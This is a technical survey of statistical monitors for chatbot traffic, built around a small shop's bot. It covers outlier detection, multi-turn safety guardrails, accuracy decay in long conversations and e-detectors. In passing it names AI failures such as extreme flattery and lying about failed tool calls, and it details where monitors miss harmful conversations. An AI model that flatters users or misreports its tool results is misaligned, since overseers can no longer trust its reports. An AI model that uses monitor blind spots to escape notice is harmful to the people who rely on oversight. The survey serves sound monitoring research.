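T3 also performed poorly on harmful prompts worded like ordinary questions. On XSTest, which contains many such prompts, its error was between 81% and 88%, even though the safe prompts came from other datasets. T3 therefore does not always detect a text just because it comes from a different source. The text probably also has to differ in style or subject.

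Length is one difference between datasets that researchers can remove. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) calculated several outlier scores from a small language model's internal states. When Saghir compared normal and unusual texts of similar length, one score's AUROC for detecting spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530, so most of its apparent success came from length. Two other scores stayed above 0.8.

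Even without a difference in length, some distance scores ranked texts in the wrong order. On hate speech, Saghir's distance score had an AUROC of 0.444, which means that hateful posts usually looked more typical than normal ones. The features did contain useful information, because a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with them. The problem can arise because a group's average squared distance from the reference has two parts:

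average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre.

Suppose normal posts score 0.1 for the distance of their centre from the reference and 9 for how much they vary, for a total of 9.1, and hateful posts score 1 and 6, for a total of 7. The centre of the hateful posts is farther away, but the posts themselves are closer on average because they vary less. Saghir found this pattern in hate speech, toxic chats and ironic tweets, but ten other evaluations showed no clear reversal.

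Ganguly and colleagues' results show similar reversals for simpler methods. On a set of harmful instructions called MaliciousInstruct, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.22, so an operator who read the highest-scoring messages first would have reached most of the harmful ones last.

### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas can't fully fix such failures, because being far from the reference data is not the same as coming from another distribution. Part of the problem is that the features can lack the necessary information, as with the classifier that had learned nothing to separate cats from dogs. To measure how much this matters, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and outlying images, which a real detector couldn't do because it wouldn't have the outliers in advance. Even this classifier couldn't separate the two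 groups completely, and with the largest image model they tested, its error on a difficult set was over 5%.

Irrelevant information causes further errors. The Mahalanobis distance weights each direction by how much the reference data vary along it, but that variation doesn't show in which directions future outliers will differ. When Li and colleagues used the outliers themselves to choose the most useful directions, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of outliers made it harder to detect others. At the shop, the directions that separate medical questions from delivery questions may not help detect customers who have started writing in another language.

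Nor would a perfect estimate of p(x), the probability of a message under the reference distribution, solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message x came from another distribution are proportional to

p(x | other distribution) / p(x).

This ratio can be small even when p(x) is low, because x may be even less likely under the other distribution. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal data that have a mean of 0 and outliers that have a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data scores a value by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Scoring by the value itself gives 0.92, because it doesn't flag large negative values, which are even rarer among the outliers than in the normal data. But choosing this score requires knowing which side of the normal data the outliers lie on.

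Nearly all of their experiments used image models, most of them classifiers. General text embeddings come from models trained on much more varied material, so they usually contain the information needed to separate medical questions from delivery questions. Missing information is probably a smaller problem for these embeddings, though it still matters for differences they represent weakly, such as the sentiment of film reviews in Xiao and Fan's tests. Irrelevant directions are likely to remain a problem, because embeddings mix subject, tone, language and length. The argument from Bayes' rule applies to any kind of data.

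Li and colleagues also criticise scores based on a classifier's uncertainty, because a classifier can be unsure which of two familiar labels fits, or confidently give a familiar label to something new. In their one experiment on text, these scores missed more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. This criticism doesn't apply to embedding distances, which don't use a classifier's confidence.

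One alternative is to train a classifier with an extra category for unusual inputs. Li and colleagues found that this works only when the training examples resemble the outliers that arrive later. The shop could use such a classifier for shifts it can foresee, such as medical and legal questions, and keep a distance score for the rest.

### Rare, novel, harmful and badly answered

An outlier flag is most useful if unusual messages are also the ones that cause trouble. But a message can be rare in current traffic, novel (absent from the reference data), harmful or badly answered without being any of the others:

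| Message to the shop | Circumstances | Property |
|---|---|---|
| "Which heater suits an orchid greenhouse?" | two similar questions in the reference data; the bot answers correctly | rare |
| "Can I run this from a home battery?" | none in the reference data, but now 3% of traffic; the bot answers correctly | novel |
| "How do I disable the tip-over switch?" | many customers ask every week; the bot refuses and explains the danger | harmful |
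| "How long do I have to return this?" | a common question, but the bot gives the old refund period | badly answered |

A nearest-neighbour score would probably flag the battery question, and also the orchid question if k is large. It would miss the other two because the reference data contain many messages like them.

These properties do overlap. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained safety classifiers on data that left out seven kinds of failure, such as extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls, then tested whether the classifiers could detect them. They set thresholds that allowed few false alarms on ordinary safe conversations. A classifier alone caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding two outlier scores, the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, caught some harmful conversations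 that the classifier missed and raised the average to 45%, a larger gain than using a classifier 20 times the size. Their benchmark also includes harmless conversations translated into Swahili, to measure how often a monitor raises an alarm only because a conversation is unusual.

Detecting bad answers requires different information from detecting unusual messages. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts outlier scores to detect wrong answers. One score measures the smallest change to the model's internal state that would make a different next token the most likely. On commonsense questions, it detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for the answer's perplexity. Both scores use the model's behaviour while it writes its answer, which a score based only on the customer's message can't do.

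## Following one conversation turn by turn

A customer asks the heater shop when a delivery will arrive, mentions a headache, and then asks whether fumes from the old heater could be the cause. Even if all three messages are common at the shop, a monitor that follows the conversation turn by turn could detect the change of subject and pass the customer to a staff member.

Some of these monitors check the customer's messages for a change of subject or a growing risk of harm. Others check the bot's replies for a loss of quality. All of them have little data, since conversations in the Bing Copilot sample averaged about four and a half messages.

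### Distance from the opening

The simplest signal compares the current turn with the first one. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, embed the user's opening request as e₀ and a summary of the conversation at turn t as e_t. The signal is

S₁(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, e_t),

which is the cosine distance between the two embeddings. It is 0 if the conversation hasn't moved and 1 if the new subject's embedding is at right angles to the old one's.

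On its own, this distance barely separated harmful conversations from harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues generated conversations of eight user turns from templates, covering three kinds of risk, and matched each harmful conversation with a harmless one on a similar topic. On 240 test conversations, the largest distance each conversation reached had an AUROC of 0.553. The AUROC was 0.99 and 1.00 for two kinds of risk but 0.00 for the third, where every harmful conversation had moved less than every harmless one. After the researchers reworded the templates, the 0.00 rose to 0.31, so the original wording probably caused part of the reversal.

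*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measures movement in three other ways: the distance between consecutive prompts, the distance between a new prompt and everything before it, and the total distance travelled so far. If a customer goes from deliveries to headaches and back, and the two subjects are at right angles, the conversation ends at distance 0 from its opening but has travelled a distance of 2. The study tracked when nine models' answers became inconsistent during conversations. Abrupt jumps between prompts raised the risk of inconsistency, while a large total distance built up gradually went with a lower risk. An alarm on total distance could therefore flag the wrong conversations.

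### Fast and slow averages

Comparing everything with the opening message gives that one message a lot of influence, and many customers open with "Hi". Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, use two exponentially weighted averages of the conversation's embeddings instead. Both follow the EWMA rule, with embeddings in place of single numbers, and the monitor rescales each average to length 1 at every turn. The fast average, s_fast, has a larger λ than the slow one, s_slow, so it gives more weight to the newest message. The monitor raises an alarm when the two point in sufficiently different directions, that is, when

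D_t = 1 − s_fast · s_slow

exceeds a threshold.

Suppose λ is 0.5 for the fast average and 0.1 for the slow one, and a customer who has asked only about a delivery switches to chest pain, a topic at right angles to the first. D_t rises to 0.22 after one message on the new topic, 0.43 after two and 0.50 after three. It then falls as the slow average catches up, reaching 0.20 after ten. If the threshold is 0.6, the monitor never raises an alarm, so the weakness of a rolling reference also appears within a single chat.

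On 496 conversations, a simple classifier using the difference between the two averages detected attempts to obtain harmful answers with an AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.684 for one using a single average and 0.656 for one using only the last turn. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two classifiers overlap widely (0.647 to 0.810 and 0.605 to 0.775), and the researchers call the result promising rather than decisive.

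### Combining several signals

Mishra and colleagues add two more signals to the distance from the opening. S₂ measures how much sensitive information about people and organisations the bot's replies have revealed so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. S₃ is positive when the bot's refusals are becoming rarer. With the default weights, the combined score is

CRA(t) = 0.35 × S₁(t)/2 + 0.45 × S₂(t) + 0.20 × σ(κ × S₃(t)),

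where CRA stands for "conversational risk accumulation", σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and κ sets how sharply it does so. If a customer moves to a completely different subject (S₁ = 1), the bot reveals nothing sensitive and its refusals show no trend, the score is 0.175 + 0 + 0.10, or 0.275. The suggested warning level is 0.45, so a change of subject can't trigger a warning by itself.

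This score did little better than distance alone, with an AUROC of 0.598. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful conversations, it flagged two thirds of the harmless ones. One reason is that S₂ counts names, and some harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing.

A small neural network that processes the signals turn by turn did much better, with an AUROC of 0.993, but this fell to 0.829 on the reworded templates. The researchers then trained a version whose internal state carries as little information as possible about the kind of risk. It scored 0.919 on both the original and reworded templates. When they trained this version on four kinds of risk and tested it on a fifth, its AUROC averaged 0.647 and ranged from 0.26 to 1.00, so it is unlikely to work well for a team that can't list the risks in advance.

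The researchers also tested the network, which was trained only on generated conversations, on conversations written by people. Its two versions reached AUROCs of 0.919 and 0.929. These scores may partly reflect differences between the sources, because the harmful conversations came from a safety-testing dataset and the harmless ones from chats that users had shared online. With the threshold chosen on generated conversations, the first version caught only 21% of the harmful conversations written by people. Qwen3Guard, a small safety classifier that takes the whole transcript as input, had an AUROC of 0.997 on the same data.

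The setting that Mishra and colleagues recommend for deployment caught every harmful test conversation and flagged none of 1,000 ordinary chats. But they also report that a lower threshold for the same network caught only 90% of the harmful conversations. Lowering a threshold can't reduce the number caught, so the two figures can't both describe the same scores.

Conversation length can invalidate such tests. In one public dataset, every harmful conversation had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn, so counting turns alone gives an AUROC of 1.

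*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) addresses a problem with monitors that average risk scores across turns. A weighted average can't exceed the highest score, so ten turns with a risk of 0.4 get the same score as one. The proposed formula adds the highest risk in the conversation, the persistence of risk across turns, and the number of different risk categories. It caught 90.8% of 588 harmful conversations and flagged 1.20% of 10,066 ordinary ones, or about 120. The harmful and ordinary conversations again came from different datasets.

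### CUSUM on a risk score

CUSUM adds up small excesses over a normal level, which suits a risk that builds gradually. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply it to a risk score r between 0 and 1. A small network computes this score at each turn from the internal activity of the chat model, before the model replies. The monitor converts the score to log-odds,

Λ_t = ln(r_t / (1 − r_t)),

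and updates the sum

G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + Λ_t − κ),

where κ is now the average log-odds in harmless conversations. It raises an alarm when G_t reaches a threshold.

Suppose κ is −3, which corresponds to a risk of about 5%, and the threshold is 4. Three turns with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have log-odds of −2.20, −1.39 and −0.85. Subtracting κ from each and adding the results gives running sums of 0.80, 2.42 and 4.57, so the monitor raises an alarm at the third turn. A rule that required a single risk above 0.5 would not have raised an alarm.

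SafeDream subtracts only the average, whereas ordinary CUSUM also subtracts an allowance. Without the allowance, the sum doesn't tend to fall during a harmless conversation, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of turns. A long enough chat will eventually cause a false alarm. This hardly matters in the main test dataset, because its conversations average about five turns.

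When the sum is fairly high but below the threshold, SafeDream uses a second small network to predict how the chat model's internal state would change over three more turns. It makes eight predictions with messages drawn from harmful conversations and eight with messages drawn from harmless ones. If the two sets of predictions end far apart, the monitor raises the alarm early.

On three datasets, SafeDream's alarms came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model first gave a harmful reply, and it falsely flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Five safety classifiers that judge each turn separately raised their alarms, on average, after the harmful reply. Removing parts of the system showed what each contributes:

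| Version | Average warning, in turns | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.11 | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | 1.49 | 13.8% |
| Without simulated futures | 0.53 | 10.2% |
| With harmful futures only | 1.01 | 25.6% |

CUSUM delayed the warnings but cut false alarms by almost half. The shop's 2,000 messages a day make up roughly 900 conversations, so a 7% false-alarm rate would still mean about 60 interruptions a day. The real rate could be higher, because GPT-4o wrote the harmless test conversations and the researchers replaced any in which a safety classifier had flagged a turn. The shop can't filter its customers' conversations that way.

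CUSUM relies on risk scores rising, but *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports many harmful conversations in which the scores did not rise.

A company that runs its own model can also use the model's internal activity to track the bot's side of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far that activity has moved, at each reply, from the pattern of the model's default assistant character. In three open models, it moved away most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy and generally stayed close in conversations about coding. A customer who starts confiding in a shop's bot might cause a similar shift, but a shop that rents its model usually can't measure it.

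### The conversation's own history or other people's

Within a conversation, the natural choice is for a detector to compare each message with the ones before it. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations*, tested this on 400 synthetic dialogues in the style of LinkedIn messages, with a median length of 11 messages. In each dialogue, a stranger writes to a professional about a collaboration, a grant, an interview or a job. Human annotators marked the first message that asks for personal information, and the researchers treated it as the point where the conversation shifts. By this definition, 316 of the dialogues contained a shift.

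The detector is a one-class model fitted to normal examples. It marks a message as an outlier (o = 1) if its outlier score is higher than those of most normal messages, and otherwise gives it o = 0. It declares a shift at the first message t where the share of outliers among the last ℓ messages reaches a set level ρ:

(1/ℓ) × (o_(t−ℓ+1) + … + o_t) ≥ ρ.

The researchers compared two sets of normal examples. The first pooled the strangers' messages from many other dialogues, using only those sent before any request for personal information. The second contained only the latest messages from the current dialogue. They also tried a rule that ignores the text and always declares a shift at the fourth message.

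| Detector | Shifts flagged | Shifts placed correctly | False alarms in dialogues without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled normal messages | 93% | 78% | 35% |
| The dialogue's own history | 100% | 87% | 99% |
| Always the fourth message | 100% | 87% | 99% |

"Placed correctly" means that the alarm came at the request or up to two messages later. The detector that used the dialogue's own history placed 87% of shifts correctly only because most requests come early. It performed exactly like the rule that ignores the text. In 69% of the fraudulent dialogues with a request, the stranger had asked by their second message, so the detector had one or two examples to learn from, and it raised an alarm at almost the first message it could score.

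Late requests are a better test. In 38 dialogues, the request came after at least six other messages. The pooled reference gave the correct placement in 32% of these, the dialogue's own history in 8%, and the fixed rule in none.

The pooled reference still gave a false alarm in about 29 of the 84 dialogues without a shift. It also needs enough examples. When the researchers set up the detector with only 40 dialogues, seven of them without a shift, it scored 0.486, slightly below the 0.5 that a detector would get by never raising an alarm. The score is the average of two rates: how often the detector placed a shift correctly, and how often it avoided a false alarm when there was no shift.

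Finding the shift also did not help to identify fraud. In the full system, a text classifier picked out suspicious dialogues, the detector checked them for a shift, and a language model judged the ones that had one. The detector found a shift in 98% of the suspicious dialogues, so it filtered out almost none of them, and removing it barely changed the system's accuracy. Honest recruiters also ask for personal details, but the language models mostly judged their requests to be fraudulent. Even the best of nine models recognised only half of the legitimate shifts.

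For the shop, these results favour a reference built from many customers' ordinary messages. But that makes the monitor much like the single-message detector with a short memory added. If the reference contains enough questions about headaches, the monitor will treat them as normal, even when the customer was just asking about a delivery date. Şenol and colleagues didn't test this, but the shop could try to catch the change of subject by using whole sequences of messages as the reference and learning which moves between subjects are common.

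### Accuracy over 100 turns

The bot's answers can also get worse while the customer stays on the same subject. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) asked how much accuracy models lose as a conversation grows, and whether a monitor without access to the right answers would detect the loss.

The first of two experiments used 48 maths problems, each split into four to nine pieces that the user revealed one at a time. A model saw either the whole conversation or only the user's messages. Including the model's own earlier replies lowered the share of correct final answers from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout's share fell from 96% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance.

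The second experiment used 100-turn dialogues about a budget, a set of warehouses, a laboratory or a project. Each turn reported events, such as a delivery or a correction, and asked a question about the current state. A program computed the exact answer. Şenol matched the difficulty of the questions to each model beforehand, then ran 30 dialogues each with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The difficulty stayed constant in some dialogues and changed at planned turns in others.

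All three models got about 60% of the answers right in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy in the later turns was about as low, at 10% to 14%, in dialogues where every question was easy, so harder questions don't explain the drop. When Şenol replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy over the same turns of the easy dialogues was 82% to 86%. The summary shortens the text, removes the model's earlier mistakes and supplies the right numbers, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters most.

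A monitor at the shop wouldn't know which answers were right. Şenol therefore tested three measures of quality that don't require this:

- Consistency is how often the model gives the same answer when it responds several times to the same conversation.
- Coherence is the absence of contradictions between consecutive steps of its reasoning.
- Stability is how similar the wording of its repeated replies is.

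For GPT-4o-mini, they changed as follows:

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Coherence fell slightly and stability rose while nearly all the answers became wrong. Consistency fell, but mostly long after accuracy had collapsed, and it rose between turns 6 and 15. A model that gave the wrong number of crates in earlier replies can calculate from that number the same way every time without contradicting itself. An alarm on falling stability would never go off, and one on rising stability would be hard to interpret because replies may also become more alike when the model is right.

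Şenol then ran five streaming detectors (CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, EWMA, DDM and ADWIN) on these measures, averaged over the last 20 turns. Şenol tried to set thresholds so that at most 5% of the dialogues with constant difficulty would cause an alarm. With the full history, this was usually impossible for accuracy, because it collapsed in those dialogues too, starting at the first turn, before any detector had seen normal behaviour. On the other measures, the detectors caught at most 11% of the planned changes within 33 turns.

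The dialogues with a correct summary are a fairer test because their only changes are the planned ones. A CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of 18 changed dialogues for Llama-3 and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3. A simple threshold on coherence detected 11 for Llama-3 and 16 for Gemma 3, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues without a change.

Two design faults worsened the detectors' results. The monitor waited for 20 turns to fill its window and then ignored the next 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, even though the first planned change came at turn 34. The ADWIN code also left out the formula's variance term, so ADWIN never raised an alarm. Şenol corrected the code and repeated the affected analyses, but the conclusions didn't change. A CUSUM without the long wait, applied to coherence, raised few false alarms but caught only 5 to 8 of the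 18 changed dialogues for each model, usually later than the same CUSUM applied to accuracy. No detector gave a reliable early warning across models.

The collapse may not carry over to the best current models. The three models in the 100-turn experiment are older and fairly small. Şenol also tried a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, but left it out because even the hardest single questions were too easy for it, so the experiment doesn't show how it would do over 100 turns. The tasks are also all arithmetic and bookkeeping. A customer who changes an order several times creates a similar task for the shop's bot, but most of the shop's conversations end long before turn 20.

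An operator can ask the model the customer's question again, with the history removed or replaced by a summary, and compare the two answers. This kind of signal deserves more study. In the maths experiment, Şenol tested a limited version that compared only whether the model was ready to answer. It predicted a later lag in readiness with an AUROC of 0.627, mostly by detecting a lag that had already begun. Comparing the answers themselves remains untested.

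### How small a drop one conversation can reveal

Some of these failures come from the measures, but shift would be hard to detect in a single conversation even with a perfect measure. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a monitor can detect, assuming each answer is correctly marked right or wrong.

Suppose the monitor averages the last W answers from each of m conversations, so it has n = mW answers. Each is right with probability p₀ before the change and p₁ = p₀ − δ after it. One right-or-wrong answer has a standard deviation of σ = √(p(1 − p)), and the average of n independent answers has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The bound follows in three steps:

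1. To keep the probability of a false alarm at α, the monitor raises an alarm when the average falls below p₀ − z_α × σ₀/√n, where z_α is the point on the normal curve with probability α above it.
2. To detect the drop with probability β, this threshold has to be at least z_β × σ₁/√n above the new accuracy p₁, where z_β is the point with probability β below it.
3. Putting the two together gives p₀ − z_α × σ₀/√n ≥ p₁ + z_β × σ₁/√n, which rearranges to

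δ ≥ (z_α × σ₀ + z_β × σ₁) / √(mW).

Take an accuracy of 80% before the change, a window of 20 answers, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. Then σ₀ is 0.4, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. The value of σ₁ depends on δ, so the solution takes a little trial and error. For one conversation, a drop of 0.24 leaves an accuracy of 0.56 and a σ₁ of 0.496, and the right-hand side is (0.658 + 0.418)/4.47, which is also 0.24. Pooling more conversations reduces the detectable drop:

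| Conversations pooled | Answers in the window | Smallest detectable drop, one look | Smallest detectable drop, 67 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 120 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 360 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The last column applies to a monitor that checks after every turn from 34 to 100 and divides the 5% among its 67 checks. If one wrong answer makes the next more likely, as it does when the bot carries a wrong total forward, the drop has to be even larger.

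Şenol also simulated the detectors on artificial streams of right and wrong answers. With a single conversation, they reached 80% detection within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 0.5, but the planned changes in the experiment lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3. Pooling six conversations reduced the detectable drop to 0.2, and pooling 18 reduced it to 0.1. On the real dialogues with a correct summary, a CUSUM on groups of six conversations detected all three types of planned change for both Llama-3 and Gemma 3. Each model had only two groups without a change, and one of these four groups caused an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is essentially unknown.

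The shop's conversations are far shorter. With five graded answers from one customer, the same formula gives a smallest detectable drop of about 0.47, from 80% to 33%, and the normal approximation is rough with so few answers. The shop could instead pool the fifth answers from a week's longer conversations and compare them with the first answers, to find out whether the bot tends to get worse as chats go on.

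But pooling only helps with problems that many conversations share at the same turn. If accuracy falls by 0.5 in one conversation out of 18, the pooled accuracy falls by less than 0.03, which is less than the detectable drop of 0.05. A monitor that pools conversations can show the shop that long chats go badly in general, but not which customer's chat is going badly now.

### Evidence that drift can level off

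Conversations don't always keep getting worse as they get longer. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's behaviour moves from that of GPT-4.1, a stronger model, given the same conversation. At each turn they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_t between the two models' next-token probabilities. In one task, models had to rewrite a passage under fixed rules over eight turns while the user kept making requests that conflicted with the rules. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal.

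They describe the divergence by the rule

D_(t+1) = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t,

where g is the systematic change, η_t is bounded noise and δ_t is now the effect of a reminder of the goal. If g pushes high values down and low values up, the divergence settles around a level they call a contextual equilibrium. To estimate this level, they fitted a straight line to the changes,

D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b × D_t,

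which gives no expected change at D* = −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D* was 20.4.

In the customer task, the divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range from early to late turns. With reminders at turns 4 and 7, the average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and scores from a language model judging how well the replies fitted the goal rose by 16% to 27%. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for LLaMA-3.1-8B to 17.6 but raised it slightly for LLaMA-3.1-70B, from 14.8 to 15.7.

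The flat curves are better evidence than the fitted lines. Dongre and colleagues take a negative b as a sign that something pulls the model back, but plain noise around a constant level also gives a b of about −1, because a high value usually comes before a lower one. The fit for LLaMA-3.1-70B has a b of −1.05. With reminders, the fit for LLaMA-3.1-8B has a b of −2.44, which implies that each deviation from the equilibrium is 1.44 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction, so the process would not settle. These estimates are not very informative because each fit uses only eight turns.

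These results are compatible with Şenol's. One task has a fixed goal, while the other involves a stock of crates that changes at every turn, and one mistake affects all later answers. Levelling off also doesn't mean that the answers are good, since accuracy in the 100-turn dialogues levelled off too, at about 10%. A monitor that took its reference from turns 21 to 40 of such a dialogue would detect almost no further change, even though about nine in ten answers were still wrong.

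## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of false alarms

A test run every hour at the 5% level produces 8.4 false alarms a week on average, and running it separately on 50 segments of the traffic produces 420. Few teams could look into that many, so it makes more sense to set the threshold by how many false alarms staff can handle.

### From a tolerable number of alarms to a threshold

Suppose a company much larger than the heater shop gets a million chat messages a day, spread evenly over 50 segments, and can tolerate one false alarm a month. If it tests each segment hourly, it runs 50 × 720 = 36,000 tests in 30 days, so each test needs a significance level of 1/36,000, or about 0.003%. The average will still be one false alarm a month if the tests depend on one another, as they do when their windows overlap, but the false alarms will tend to cluster.

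The stricter level cuts false alarms by a factor of 1,800 but makes detection slower, because the test needs 3.8 times as many messages. The formula for the shop's outlier flag still applies, with 4.03 in place of 1.645 as the point on the normal curve. The flag fires on 1% of normal messages and half of those of a new kind. If the new kind makes up 1% of a segment, the test needs about 2,550 messages at the 5% level and 9,800 at the stricter one. Each segment gets 833 messages an hour, so the window grows from three hours to twelve.

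Very strict significance levels cause practical problems. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles can't produce a p-value below about 0.001, so the company would need about 36,000 shuffles. The normal approximation is also inaccurate this far into the tail. For a count of flags in 9,800 messages, it gives a threshold that would cause more than twice the intended number of false alarms, so the company should use exact binomial probabilities.

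Searching for when a change began also increases the number of tests. Song simulated sequences with no change and set a threshold that gave false alarms in about 5% of cases when comparing the two halves. When the search could choose the best of 73 places to split the sequence, the same threshold gave false alarms in 30% to 51% of cases. Setting the threshold from the largest value the same search finds in unchanged data brought the rate back to about 5%.

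### Three kinds of guarantee

Let T be the time of the first alarm when nothing has changed. Designers of detectors promise one of three things about it:

| Guarantee | Promise |
|---|---|
| Average run length | the mean of T is at least γ |
| False alarm by a fixed date | the probability that T comes by date H is at most α |
| False alarm over the whole stream | the probability that T ever comes is at most α |

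The whole-stream guarantee is the strongest. It limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which makes the average run length infinite because on some streams the detector never raises one. A guarantee on average run length is much weaker. For example, a detector with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each hour has an average run length of 1,000 hours. Yet it has a 9.5% chance of a false alarm in the first 100 hours and a 63% chance in the first 1,000, and it will certainly raise one eventually.

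Many false alarms can also come well before the average run length. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a rule that raises an alarm at the first observation with probability one half and otherwise waits until the seventh. Its average run length is (1 + 7)/2 = 4, but half of its false alarms come at the first observation.

A more realistic example from the same paper is a control chart with an average run length of 100 and a low threshold for the first observation only. The chance of a false alarm is 10% at that observation and about 0.9% at each later one. The chart detects an immediate shift of one standard deviation at the first observation 39% of the time, compared with 9% for the best rule that limits the chance of a false alarm at that observation to 1%. The chart is slightly slower to detect later shifts, with a worst-case average delay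 of 11.5 observations instead of 10.8.

This matters in a chat deployment because staff reset detectors after every alarm, model update or change of reference data. If the chart gets one observation a day and staff reset it weekly, it has a 15% chance of a false alarm each week, about twice the chance implied by its average run length of 100 days.

### E-detectors

An e-detector guarantees an average run length and also limits early false alarms. If its threshold is b, the average run length is at least b, and the probability of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/b. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, introduced the method, which works like a gambler betting that the traffic has changed:

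1. For each possible observation, choose a factor L that is never negative and averages at most 1 while nothing has changed.
2. Before each observation, add one fresh dollar to the money at stake.
3. Multiply the total by the factor for the new observation, so that M_t = L_t × (M_(t−1) + 1), starting from M_0 = 0.
4. Raise an alarm when M_t reaches b.

The gambler starts a new bet with each new dollar, in case the change begins at that moment. While nothing has changed, the gambler's expected total is at most the amount paid in, which is one dollar per observation. So the expected value of M at the alarm is at most the expected number of observations before it. Since M is at least b at the alarm, that expected number, the average run length, is also at least b.

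Suppose the shop calls a day "high" if it has more flags than 80% of normal days, and bets that half of all days will be high after a change. The factor is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 on high days and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 on others, which averages 1 on normal traffic. With a threshold of 100, a week might look like this:

| Day | High? | Calculation | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.625 × (0 + 1) | 0.6 |
| 2 | yes | 2.5 × (0.625 + 1) | 4.1 |
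| 3 | yes | 2.5 × (4.06 + 1) | 12.7 |
| 4 | no | 0.625 × (12.66 + 1) | 8.5 |
| 5 | yes | 2.5 × (8.54 + 1) | 23.8 |
| 6 | yes | 2.5 × (23.84 + 1) | 62.1 |
| 7 | yes | 2.5 × (62.09 + 1) | 157.7, alarm |

Replacing M + 1 with the larger of M and 1 gives a version of CUSUM. At the same threshold, this version never raises its alarm earlier than the one that uses M + 1.

If half of all days are high after the change, independently of one another, the logarithm of M grows by about 0.223 a day on average. Shin and colleagues' bound then limits the average delay to at most 31 days. Raising the threshold from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the guaranteed run length by ten and adds only about 10 days, or ln(10)/0.223, to the bound.

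The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an operator who doesn't know how large the next shift will be can average e-detectors designed for different sizes. Taking the largest value would generally break the guarantee. The company with 50 segments could average 50 e-detectors and have a single average run length for all its traffic. If only one segment changed, that segment's e-detector would have to reach about 50 times the threshold, which would add about 18 days at the growth rate above.

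The shop must know its normal level to make these bets. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes this requirement by calculating M for every possible normal level and raising an alarm only when the smallest M reaches the threshold. An alarm then means that no single unchanged level fits the data well.

Some changes cannot be reliably detected however long the operator waits. In *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, Ramdas (2026) proves that, for independent observations, a detector that meets the t/b limit can reliably catch a change only if some event in a finite batch of data is more probable after the change than under every distribution that counts as normal. For example, if the shop counts any share of injury questions up to 3% as normal, no such detector can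 reliably catch a rise from 1% to 3% by counting those questions.

### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale also places bets, but it needs no model of normal traffic because it uses only the ranks of the observations:

1. Give each message an outlier score by a fixed rule.
2. Calculate p, the share of all scores so far that are lower than the new one, breaking ties at random.
3. Multiply the capital, which starts at 1, by f(p), where f is never negative and averages 1 over the range from 0 to 1.
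4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α.

With f(p) = p + ½, a message that scores higher than 90% of the others multiplies the capital by 1.4, and one that scores higher than only 10% multiplies it by 0.6. The method assumes that the messages are exchangeable, meaning every order of the same messages is equally probable. Then p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores, so the game is fair. A fair game that starts with a capital of 1 reaches 1/α with probability at most α. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) explains that if the alarm is set at 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

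The weakness is that the capital shrinks while nothing changes. *Testing randomness* (2019) describes this as a tradeoff for the chance to detect a change, and notes that the capital may take a long time to recover if the change comes late. With f(p) = p + ½, the capital typically falls by about 4.4% per message. After 1,000 unchanged messages it is about 10⁻²⁰, and the bets have to make up that loss before they can cause an alarm.

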